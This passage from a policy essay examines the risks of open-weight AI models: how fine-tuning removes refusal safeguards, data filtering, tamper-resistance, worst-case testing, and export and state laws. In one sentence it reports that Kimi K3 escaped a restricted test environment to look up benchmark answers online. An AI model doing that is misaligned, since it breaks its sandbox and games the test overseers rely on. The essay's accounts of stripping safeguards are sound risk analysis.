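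Trials with people are slow and expensive, so a quicker method is to compare a new model's test scores with those of the best open model already available. K3 scored eight percentage points higher than that model on browser flaws and got six steps further on the simulated network. Developers can also watch for incidents after a release, but by then nobody can withdraw the model.

The usual objection to judging releases by their marginal risk is that small increases can add up. If each new model makes some crime 5 per cent easier than the last, every publisher can truthfully say that its release changes little, but after twenty releases the crime is about 2.65 times as easy (1.05²⁰). In under five months, open models went from GLM-5.2, which stalled at step 11 in AISI's tests, to K3.1 Pro, which tied with Mythos 5. K3 and GLM-5.3 came in between.

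Timing creates a similar problem. If two publishers plan to release equally capable models a month apart, the first can argue that it is only bringing the harm forward by a month, and the second that the harm is already possible. Both are right about their own release, but the public would be much safer if neither model were released.

A fixed baseline avoids this. An assessor could compare every model with what people could do at some set date, or with no AI at all, as Hong and colleagues did. But the latest publisher then gets blamed for everything its predecessors made possible. Reporting both figures seems sensible, since the fixed-baseline figure shows the total change and the other helps in deciding about one release.

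### Old models and better defences

CFCs in old refrigerators leak away over the years, but a copy of K3 will work as well in 2036 as it does now. However, defenses against it can improve. If software makers fix every flaw K3 can find, it will be a poor tool for breaking into up-to-date systems, however many copies exist.

The difficulty is old systems, which can stay vulnerable for years. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable computers get an update each year. After three years an eighth are still vulnerable, and an attacker can find them by scanning the internet. Many will belong to hospitals, small firms and town councils that can't easily replace their equipment. An old AI model therefore stays useful for attacking these computers long after it has lost its value against well-maintained ones.

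Some defences don't require finding the flaw first. Backups limit what an extortionist can demand, and dividing a network into separate parts limits how far an intruder gets. AISI cites advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic security and also to use AI for defence. In tests in December, neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network.

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), AISI reported that these two closed OpenAI models broke into the test network in every completed run, though with their safeguards off, some extra starting access and no active defenders. GPT-6 Astra was already in use by October. If open-weight models stay about five months behind closed ones at hacking, one could do the same by spring 2027.

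## Whether a model can be made safe before its weights are published

An open-weight model that matched today's best closed ones would be less alarming if its developer had left out the ability to break into networks, much as CFC makers switched to selling less harmful gases. But anyone with the model's weights can train it further to try to restore that ability, whereas nobody can turn the coolant in a new refrigerator back into CFC-12 at home.

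### Training a model to refuse

The usual safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on many examples of declining dangerous requests. This takes little computation, and the model keeps nearly all its useful abilities. The model may also refuse some legitimate work, as Hugging Face's investigators found with the closed models they tried in July.

Refusals don't last long once other people can change the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that further training has consistently undone such safeguards within dozens of steps, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Even harmless fine-tuning, such as adapting a model to a company's documents, can weaken them. People who want a model without refusals often don't need to train anything, because others have already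 shared thousands of such versions. Hundreds are versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

This is probably because refusal training teaches a model not to share information, such as how a toxin works, but leaves that information in its weights.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea that a model can't reveal what it never learned by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text, while the others were trained on text with most of the biology documents that might help someone make a weapon removed.

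The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which came to between 8 and 9 per cent of the total. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small AI classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

O'Brien and his co-workers then tested the models with questions on biology that overlaps with weapons work but is harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test, where random guessing would score 25. So they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and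 common sense.

The filtered models also resisted further training on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models whose developers had added safeguards after the main training did. Harmless further training didn't bring the knowledge back either.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is a small amount, about 0.05 per cent of the models' original training data, and that training on them costs less than $100 in computing. They expect an attacker to have more trouble finding suitable text. The harmless research dataset and tests they used cost their makers over $200,000, and few people could write a dangerous equivalent.

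In an October 2026 follow-up, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues tested filtering when the data is easy to find. Their models learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

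Removing viral data from training mainly reduced models' skill at predicting viral mutations, and the effect was greater in larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, this skill improved only 36 per cent as much in filtered models as in unfiltered ones (with a wide plausible range of 13 to 60 per cent), while skill with other proteins improved 99 per cent as much. But viral sequences are mostly public, and further training on them restored nearly all the lost performance for at most about $80.

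Reversing the filter took more computation for larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger ones. But larger models also take more computation to train. By the usual formula, the largest protein model took about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations to train, and reversing its filter took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹, or 0.4 per cent as many. Kimi K3 may have cost $19 million to train. If the proportions in the two experiments held for a model that expensive, reversing its filter would cost about $10,000 to $80,000, which would put off an amateur but not a well-funded group.

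*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) also found that filtering works better in larger models. But its results conflict with the protein study's on whether larger models need a larger share of their original training to recover the filtered capabilities, so that remains very uncertain.

### What filtering leaves in place

A model can still use information that was filtered out of its training data if the information is supplied later. O'Brien and his co-workers found that filtered models answered well when each question included a relevant scientific abstract. They point out that someone who can find the document could read it without the model. This is only partly reassuring, because a novice might not understand it. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of how much worse a large filtered model with a search tool performs on realistic tasks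 than an unfiltered one.

Filtering is also better at removing facts than at changing behaviour. Removing toxic text from training data has sometimes made models easier to prompt into producing toxic text, perhaps because a model needs some examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. Filtering out text about viruses would not have stopped K3 from escaping a restricted test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

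The results of filtering training data depend on how thoroughly the developer does it. According to Casper and colleagues, removing a whole field of science seems to work better than removing a niche topic, and OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss was ineffective. They find it hard to say why some filters work and others don't, because developers rarely disclose how much they removed. Bengio and colleagues call filtering promising for open-weight models, but warn that it can be expensive, remove the wrong documents and lower the quality of the training data.

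Removing a whole field from a model's training data makes the model less useful to people who work in that field. A model trained without virology is of little use to a vaccine researcher, even if it does well on general tests. Some developers of specialised biology models have accepted this. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi, and the data for the public version of the protein model ESM3 left out a large set of viral proteins.

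Another method might avoid some of the loss. The developer confines the dangerous knowledge to a small group of weights during training, then publishes the model without those weights. It can keep the complete model on its own servers for researchers whose identity it has checked. Vaccine researchers would still depend on a closed service for part of their work, which many users of open weights hope to avoid.

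### Taking the hacking out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to apply these researchers' approach to hacking instead of biology. When it announced K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the training so that the release wouldn't extend what freely available models could do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws, including results for a version trained with that material left in.

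| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. An attacker who moved on to a new target after every failure would need about 12 per cent more targets to get the same number of successes, if real targets resembled the test.

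On this test Moonshot achieved its stated aim, because DeepSeek's open model scored higher. But adding little to what people can already do doesn't make a release safe. In AISI's December tests, K3.1 Pro didn't refuse to attack and did about as well as Claude Mythos 5.

The cuts may have done so little partly because they came late. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more late-stage training, so Moonshot could remove material only from that stage. Whatever K3 had already learned about hacking was still in the weights. O'Brien and his co-workers, by contrast, filtered their data before training began.

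The released model was still very good at programming. It scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. Moonshot would have to compare that with the uncut version's score on the same test to find out how much the cuts reduced its ordinary programming ability.

### Why biology is easier to leave out than hacking

O'Brien and his co-workers suspect that filtering training data works well for removing precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the data. Much of what would help someone make a biological weapon fits that description. A developer can discard less than a tenth of the training documents and get a model that lacks most of this knowledge but still writes good letters and fixes spreadsheets.

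Hacking is much closer to a skill that customers pay for. A model trained without any documents about cyberattacks would still learn how programs use memory, what happens when they receive unexpected input, and how to read other people's code. Repairing a flaw and exploiting one both require all of this knowledge. The request that led to the June shutdown of Claude Fable 5 could have come from a programmer or an attacker. A developer probably couldn't remove a model's ability to exploit flaws without also damaging its ability to repair them.

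Models that write code also learn by practice. A developer can let a model try thousands of solutions, run each one, and reward those that work. Practising repairs this way could teach the model a lot about how software breaks, even if its training data contains no documents on hacking. A model can get much less practice of this kind in biology, because a real experiment needs a laboratory and can take weeks.

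Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an unsolved problem. They also ask whether models can work out dangerous knowledge from harmless material, which would weaken filtering in biology too. The protein experiments showed little sign of this. A model's skill with one family of viruses came mostly from data on that family, and removing that data did little harm to its skill with other families. But the largest of those models had 3 billion weights and did not reason in words, so the experiments are weak evidence about a model of K3's size.

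### Training a model to resist changes

Some researchers try to make the safeguards themselves harder to undo. In one approach, the developer imitates an attacker during training by modifying the model to make it dangerous, measuring how well that works, and adjusting the original weights so that the same kind of modification works less well. Another approach, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal calculations when a dangerous subject comes up. Developers can apply such methods after the main training, which makes them far cheaper than retraining the model from scratch on filtered data.

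So far, these methods have performed better in their developers' tests than in independent ones. Casper and colleagues say that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but that the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers try to break them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Resistance to change is also a drawback in an open-weight model, since many people download one to adapt it.

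The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, but those that also had circuit breaking mostly couldn't. But none of the defences in the paper withstood a combination of attacks. O'Brien and his co-workers also tried teaching models false biology, in the hope that errors would be harder to correct than gaps would be to fill. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and in many cases the models answered more of the dangerous questions correctly afterwards.

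### Testing a deliberately worsened version

A developer that can't stop others from changing its model can find out, before publishing it, how dangerous they could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI before the company published gpt-oss, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained private versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave a version web access and rewarded it for success at tasks related to creating threats. For hacking, they trained a version on "capture-the-flag" problems, security puzzles solved by breaking into a program or system.

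The worsened versions still did less well than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology with other open-weight models, but wouldn't advance the frontier by much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss.

This kind of testing does not make the published model less useful. It requires staff time and computing power, and the developer temporarily has to keep a more dangerous model secure. It protects people only if the developer is willing to cancel or delay a release after a bad result.

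The main weakness of worst-case testing is that an attacker may get more out of a model than the testers did. When Moonshot published K3's weights in July, the model solved a third of the tasks on the company's hacking test. By October Moonshot had trained it much further, and the uncut version solved 90.5 per cent. A worst-case test in July that allowed for only a little extra training could have badly underestimated what those weights could become. Few outsiders have Moonshot's chips and expertise, so the July estimate might have been about right for a criminal gang but far too low for a government. Testers therefore need to say which attacker they are imitating, as Zhang recommends. He also quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canadian MPs that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

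Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with whatever other models existed at the time, used internal rules and had no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported such a test before release.

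Outside testers could repeat the work if a developer gave them time. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a service for twelve days before publishing the weights, and Casper and colleagues recommend gradual releases because developers can still change their plans if something goes wrong. But testers who can only send requests to a model can't find out what further training would do to it. They would need the developer to share the weights privately or let them fine-tune the model on its servers.

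### What this needs from developers

Filtering works best if developers decide on it before the main training, when it is hardest to know whether it will succeed. A developer may discover only at the end of a long run that its filter missed too much, and would then have to publish a flawed model, keep it private or pay for another run. Sharing tested filters would reduce that risk. Developers would have to be more careful about sharing the material they remove, since it would give an attacker a ready-made collection. O'Brien and his co-workers published their models and filtering code but withheld the documents that the filter had caught.

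Every leading publisher also has to take part. Moonshot's cuts did little to protect the public while DeepSeek offered a model that was better at the same hacking tasks. A publisher that is alone in filtering may lose biology or security customers to one that doesn't filter. If all the leading publishers filter, none of them loses customers to the others for this reason.

It is easier to get every developer to filter properly when there are few of them. Suppose each has an independent 95 per cent chance of doing so. For the five publishers that have a good case for being near the front, the chance that all of them do is about 77 per cent. If the 21 or more national projects that train models from scratch joined those five near the front, the chance would fall to about 26 per cent. Most of those projects are far behind the front today.

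A few developers can also influence a very large number of models. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments suggest that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't bring back a subject that was left out of a model's main training. If Alibaba leaves a subject out of a Qwen model in this way, most of the modified versions that other people make will probably lack it too. Nobody would have to find or persuade the thousands of people who make those versions.

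Filtering can't do as much about hacking, so developers would also have to agree on how bad a worst-case result must be to stop a release. Five companies could plausibly check one another's tests before publishing, but thirty would find that much harder, particularly if some had spent their whole budget on a model that failed the tests.

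## What governments require before weights are published

A government can make filters and worst-case tests a legal condition of publishing weights, without waiting for developers to agree on them. The condition has to apply before the weights go online, while officials can still demand more tests, ask for changes or forbid the release. Afterwards they can only deal with the copies. In 2026 China began to build a control that applies before release, and European law already required tests of the largest models. American federal law had almost nothing that would stop a developer from publishing.

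### Beijing's talks with developers

China's rules matter most, since most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In the weeks before Kimi K3's launch, the Commerce Ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, cites three unnamed people on the meetings. Two said the limits might cover open models as well as closed ones, though perhaps only future models. One said officials had also discussed making any leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law.

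Safety was probably only part of the reason. Two of Reuters' sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Claude Mythos against China. That worry would explain why China wants a comparable model of its own, but a wish to keep valuable technology at home better explains why it would stop foreigners from downloading Chinese models. In April the state planning agency had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. Either motive keeps models off the internet, but a policy meant to protect the industry could change as soon as publishing looked better for the industry.

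Chinese legal experts had already proposed a tiered system at a roundtable in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to make a simple filing, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay private or inside China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary.

None of this stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3's weights, ten days after Xi Jinping's July speech in favour of open source.

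### The draft catalogue of 16 October

China controls technology exports through an official catalogue. According to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, companies may not export technologies listed as prohibited, and they need a licence for those listed as restricted. To export any other technology, they only have to register the contract. The catalogue protects China's industrial leads as well as its security. A revision in July 2025, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, added several techniques for making lithium-ion batteries.

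On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports (商务部, 2026). Of the 40, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The proposal would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the export of the other 26. The AI examples below come from Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) and from the ministry's answers to reporters, in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

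| Proposed status | Examples in AI |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Using AI to write malicious code and keep altering it |
| Prohibited | Core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data |
| Prohibited | AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence or core government work |
| Restricted | Using AI to help find software flaws |
| Restricted | Designs for AI chips with stacked or closely packed parts |
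| Restricted | Voiceprint recognition |

The second and third prohibitions protect Chinese secrets and do little for foreigners' safety. The ministry gave a different reason for the first, saying that criminals or hostile groups might obtain such tools and use them to attack infrastructure. A similar worry was behind the American shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June.

The ministry also explained which ways of taking a model abroad would count as exports. 谢 and 黄 (2026) report the explanation in Chinese in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) covers much of it in English.

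| How a restricted model reaches people abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a connection to the developer's servers | No control |
| As a light version on the user's own device | No control |
| On the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, which the ministry may grant automatically |
| On local servers abroad that the developer doesn't control | Licence |
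| Through an open-source release | Licence, which the ministry may grant automatically |
| By copying a model that is already public | No control |

In June the US Commerce Department had cut off foreigners who used a model through Anthropic's servers without holding its weights. The Chinese draft does not restrict such users and focuses on transfers of the technology itself. That makes sense if the aim is to keep control, because a developer can still cut off someone who depends on its servers.

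The last two rows together mean that the control would apply to an open-weight model only once, before publication. A developer that wants to release a restricted model needs a licence because the model isn't yet public. Once the model is published, the control no longer applies. The ministry promises to license open-source releases automatically, almost as soon as the developer reports them, so it would learn what developers were publishing but wouldn't normally stop them. However, no licence is available for a prohibited technology.

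*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a comment from the American think tank CNAS (2026), described the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. "Potential" seems right. The ministry presented the automatic licences as support for open source, and said most AI technology would remain free to export. But once developers have to report every release of a restricted model, the ministry could end automatic licences for the most capable ones by changing a list, without a new law.

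### Registration and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The ministry began asking for information while the catalogue was still a draft. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list has had to register first, even for an export already under way. Registration applies to sales of ownership, licences for use abroad, transfers of control to a foreign owner, and any other case the ministry names.

Publishing weights fits the second category best, because the publisher licenses people everywhere to use them. Chinese authorities evidently agree. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, released the news on 22 October.

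Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro the next day and published the weights on 4 November, so the release fell under the interim rule if the model contained any listed technology. It probably did, at least on a broad reading, because the draft would restrict the use of AI to find software flaws, and K3.1 Pro is good at exploiting them. On that reading, though, the list would cover almost every good programming model. The ministry says it has set specific technical limits for most of the listed technologies, which should narrow the list's scope.

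Even if the rule applied, it couldn't have stopped the release, because the ministry's announcement calls only for registration, with no step at which officials approve or refuse. The form was also designed for ordinary sales. It has fields for the recipient, destination and expected price, but anyone in any country could download K3.1 Pro for free.

The draft may still have influenced Moonshot's decision to cut cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training. The company announced the cuts a week after the ministry proposed banning exports of malicious-code technology. A week is too short to retrain a model of that size, but Moonshot could have anticipated the proposal because the ministry's talks with other developers had been public since July. Moonshot gave a different reason for the cuts, but the draft could also have contributed.

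The consultation closed on 15 November. No final catalogue seems to have followed by early December, and the duty to register continues until one takes effect.

### American export law and the exception for publishing

In January 2025, the Biden administration put model weights under export control for the first time. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered weights that foreign companies had produced with American chips, according to Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New US Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025). It exempted open models because officials thought their benefits outweighed the threat.

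A second exemption covered closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. If one developer published a very capable model, others could export closed models up to that level without a licence. The rule's drafters had in effect accepted that one public release makes it pointless to control equally capable models elsewhere. The rule never took full effect, as the Trump administration said in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

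The exemption for open models followed the export rules' older exception for published material. This is strange for a dangerous model, because the developer may need a licence to send unpublished weights to one customer in Singapore but may not need one to post them where everyone there can download them.

The Commerce Department has closed this gap once before, for guns. Since 2020 it has required a licence to post files online that are ready to make a firearm on a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool, even though posting would otherwise count as publication. The department could write a similar exception for weights above some level of danger. Cremean (2026), in *AI Export Controls*, finds that the Export Control Reform Act authorises controls on commercial AI as a technology with both civilian and military uses, but notes that open-source software complicates them. Such a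 rule would bind Amazon, OpenAI and Nvidia, but it would have much less effect on Moonshot unless Washington revived its claim over models trained on American chips and found a way to enforce it.

The US government's voluntary review of new models, introduced in 2026, excludes open models. OpenAI ran worst-case tests of gpt-oss on its own initiative, and another American developer could publish a stronger model without running any.

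### California, New York and Illinois

State laws require more, mostly documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model. The law's definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model, so publishing weights counts, and the same reporting requirement applies to open and closed models. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

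New York's RAISE Act applies similar duties from 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

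The same rules affect developers differently depending on whether they host their models or publish the weights. A company that hosts its model can see a customer using it for an attack and report the incident within hours. A company that publishes the weights can't see how people use them, so it can't report an incident until someone else, such as the police or a journalist, tells it. California also requires large developers to explain how they protect "unreleased" weights from theft, a duty that ends once they publish the weights.

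California's definition of a frontier model may miss Kimi K3 altogether. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, so it would reach the threshold at

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or 160 trillion. That is about ten times the amount of text Meta used for Llama 3.1. Practice on programming tasks would count as well, but K3 could fall well short of the limit and still be one of the most capable open models in the world. If it did qualify, California would still have trouble collecting a fine from a company in Beijing.

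None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission. State legislatures have twice passed bills that came closer to requiring it. California's SB 1047, passed in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but only the copies they controlled, since no developer that published its weights could have complied otherwise. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. New York's legislature passed a similar ban on release in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it out of the final law.

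### Licensing weights and free speech

An American law that required permission to publish weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Earlier disputes over encryption show how it might go. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999. It found that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint because officials could refuse a licence for almost any reason, without firm deadlines or proper court review. The court later withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did.

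Under the relaxed rules, people who published encryption source code had to email the government the web address, but they did not need permission. The Chinese ministry now promises much the same for open-source releases.

Weights are harder to protect as speech than source code. Bernstein wrote his program, and other mathematicians could read it as an explanation of his ideas, but nobody writes a model's weights or can read a trillion of them. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that computer code is speech but allowed the government to restrict what the code does, so long as it didn't restrict much more speech than necessary. A court could take the same approach to a model that breaks into networks.

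The procedure would matter as much as the definition of speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about a film board, the Supreme Court ruled that officials who censor work before publication must decide quickly, and must go to court and prove their case if they want to forbid publication. A licensing law for weights would be legally safer if it followed the same steps. For example, it could give testers 30 days, let the developer publish if the testers found nothing above a stated limit, and require the government to ask a judge for any longer delay.

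Thirty days may be enough to run a set of automated hacking tests, but not a laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices. A government that must prove its case quickly will therefore have more trouble with biology, where evidence is slowest to collect, than with hacking.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, including by offering it for download, to follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers whose models aren't open-source must also give regulators and business customers technical documentation and, if they are based outside Europe, appoint a representative there.

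The exemption does not cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which the Act presumes to pose "systemic risk". Developers of these models have the same obligations whether the models are open or closed. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

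If Moonshot trained K3 on as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1, that training used slightly less computation than the EU's threshold for systemic risk, while Llama 3.1 used nearly four times the threshold. The EU could therefore require more of Meta for Llama 3.1, a weaker model from 2024, than of Moonshot for K3, though K3's later training may well have taken it over the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, which seem a better criterion than computation.

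K3's licence might matter more than its size. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption if it makes some commercial users get separate permission, and Moonshot requires that of large companies that sell access to K3. Moonshot would therefore lose the exemption even if K3 were below the threshold, and would have to give the Commission full documentation and appoint a representative in Europe.

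Under the guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model usually becomes responsible for it as a new model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For K3, that would be roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Removing K3's refusals would take a tiny fraction of that, so the Act's duties for model developers don't apply to the many people who publish versions without them.

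Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a developer that has published the weights could remove them only from its own pages.

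Europe has its own reason to be careful about using these powers. *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*, from the European think tank CFG, describes a choice between closed American models and open Chinese ones, and warns that relying uncritically on the Chinese ones would replace one dependency with another. If the Commission drove Chinese publishers away, European companies could keep their existing models but would depend more on American suppliers for new ones.

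### Tiers and safe harbours

Most proposals for open models now fall between free publication and a ban. Özcan and colleagues write that governments from Brussels to Beijing are promoting open AI while leaving its risks largely unaddressed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release, in which how open a model should be depends on a risk assessment. The Chinese roundtable's three tiers follow the same idea, with the state assigning models to tiers. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls for testing every sufficiently capable model, and the results could be used in these risk assessments.

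A middle tier could also require a delay. A developer would first offer the model through its own service, then share the weights with approved testers, and publish them only after a fixed period. Moonshot already did the first part when it hosted K3.1 Pro for twelve days before release. With open models five months behind closed ones and a defence that takes twelve months, making every leading publisher wait three months would reduce the time people are exposed from seven months to four. Publishers could earn money from the hosted model in the meantime, which might make the rule easier to accept, though Moonshot's shortage of chips would limit how much it could earn.

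Tiers are hard to apply because someone has to assign each model to one before anyone knows what others will do with it. An assessor might reasonably have put K3 in the middle tier in July and been wrong by October, after Moonshot had trained it further.

A legal safe harbour protects a developer from certain lawsuits if the developer meets stated conditions, such as worst-case testing or filtered training data. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, an American bill from 2025, took this approach to AI products used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Developers would have received some immunity in exchange for publishing documents about a model's design and limits. A version for open weights could make protection conditional on proof of testing. Unlike a licence requirement, it wouldn't forbid developers who didn't meet the conditions from publishing, so it would be much less vulnerable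 to a free-speech challenge.

Whether a safe harbour persuades a developer to run tests depends on how much the developer fears being sued. If the tests cost $5 million and there is a 2 per cent chance that the model leads to a court award of $1 billion, the expected loss is $20 million, so a rich company should pay for the tests to get the protection. A start-up with only $100 million to lose has an expected loss of $2 million and might skip them. A developer that American courts can't reach has no reason to want the protection. Safe harbours would therefore improve the behaviour of Amazon and OpenAI, but licensing or foreign governments would still be needed to deal with publishers that don't expect to pay damages.

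### Whether American and Chinese limits could work together

The Montreal Protocol gave each country a limit and left it to control its own producers. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for open weights, could try the same, since each can regulate its own developers but can't easily regulate the other's. In September they at least started to talk, setting up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

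China and the United States also worry about some of the same abilities. The Chinese draft would prohibit exports of AI-driven malicious code, and hacking was the ability that alarmed Washington in June. The biomedical part of the draft would ban exports of techniques for genetically modifying disease-causing microbes, or for making them stronger by growing them through many generations, according to Yicai Global. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a model that could teach those techniques. If it did, Chinese developers couldn't lawfully publish one, and the United States would have good reason to welcome that.

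China could make the catalogue stricter by announcement, but the United States would need a new export rule or an act of Congress, which it would then have to defend in the Supreme Court. Chinese negotiators might reasonably ask why they should restrain Moonshot while Amazon remained free to publish.

The next difficulty is deciding what to count. The Protocol's negotiators could add up tonnes of CFC, weighting each kind by the damage it does. The nearest equivalent for AI is training computation, which is easy to write into a treaty but ranks Llama 3.1 above K3. Tests would measure the danger more directly. For instance, both countries could bar developers from publishing any model that can complete more than half of an agreed set of attacks. On Moonshot's own hacking tasks, K3 would have stayed under that limit and K3.1 Pro would have exceeded it. But K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training,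 so the limit would have to apply to a model after extra training, and the two countries would have to agree on how much.

A limit on publication is in one way easier to check than the CFC ban, because a developer can't secretly publish a model for everyone to download. Within weeks of K3's release, American and British testers had reported on what it could do. But by then people have already downloaded copies, so the penalty has to be severe enough to deter the first breach.

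A government could also arrange a leak and blame thieves. Investigators could identify the model by comparing the leaked copy's outputs with those of the developer's service, but they couldn't easily tell who had leaked it. An agreement would need to hold each government responsible for leaks from its developers, whatever the explanation, as the Montreal Protocol held each country to its national limit regardless of which factory exceeded its quota.

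Testing models before release would be better than catching a breach afterwards. The Chinese draft leaves room for some testing, perhaps by accident, because it doesn't count access through a developer's servers as an export. American testers could send questions to an unreleased Chinese model without a licence for that access, but giving them the weights would be an export. To find out what further training could do, the testers would have to work inside the developer's data centre and leave without a copy of the weights. Chip companies and banks let outsiders in on similar terms, though usually not outsiders from a rival government.

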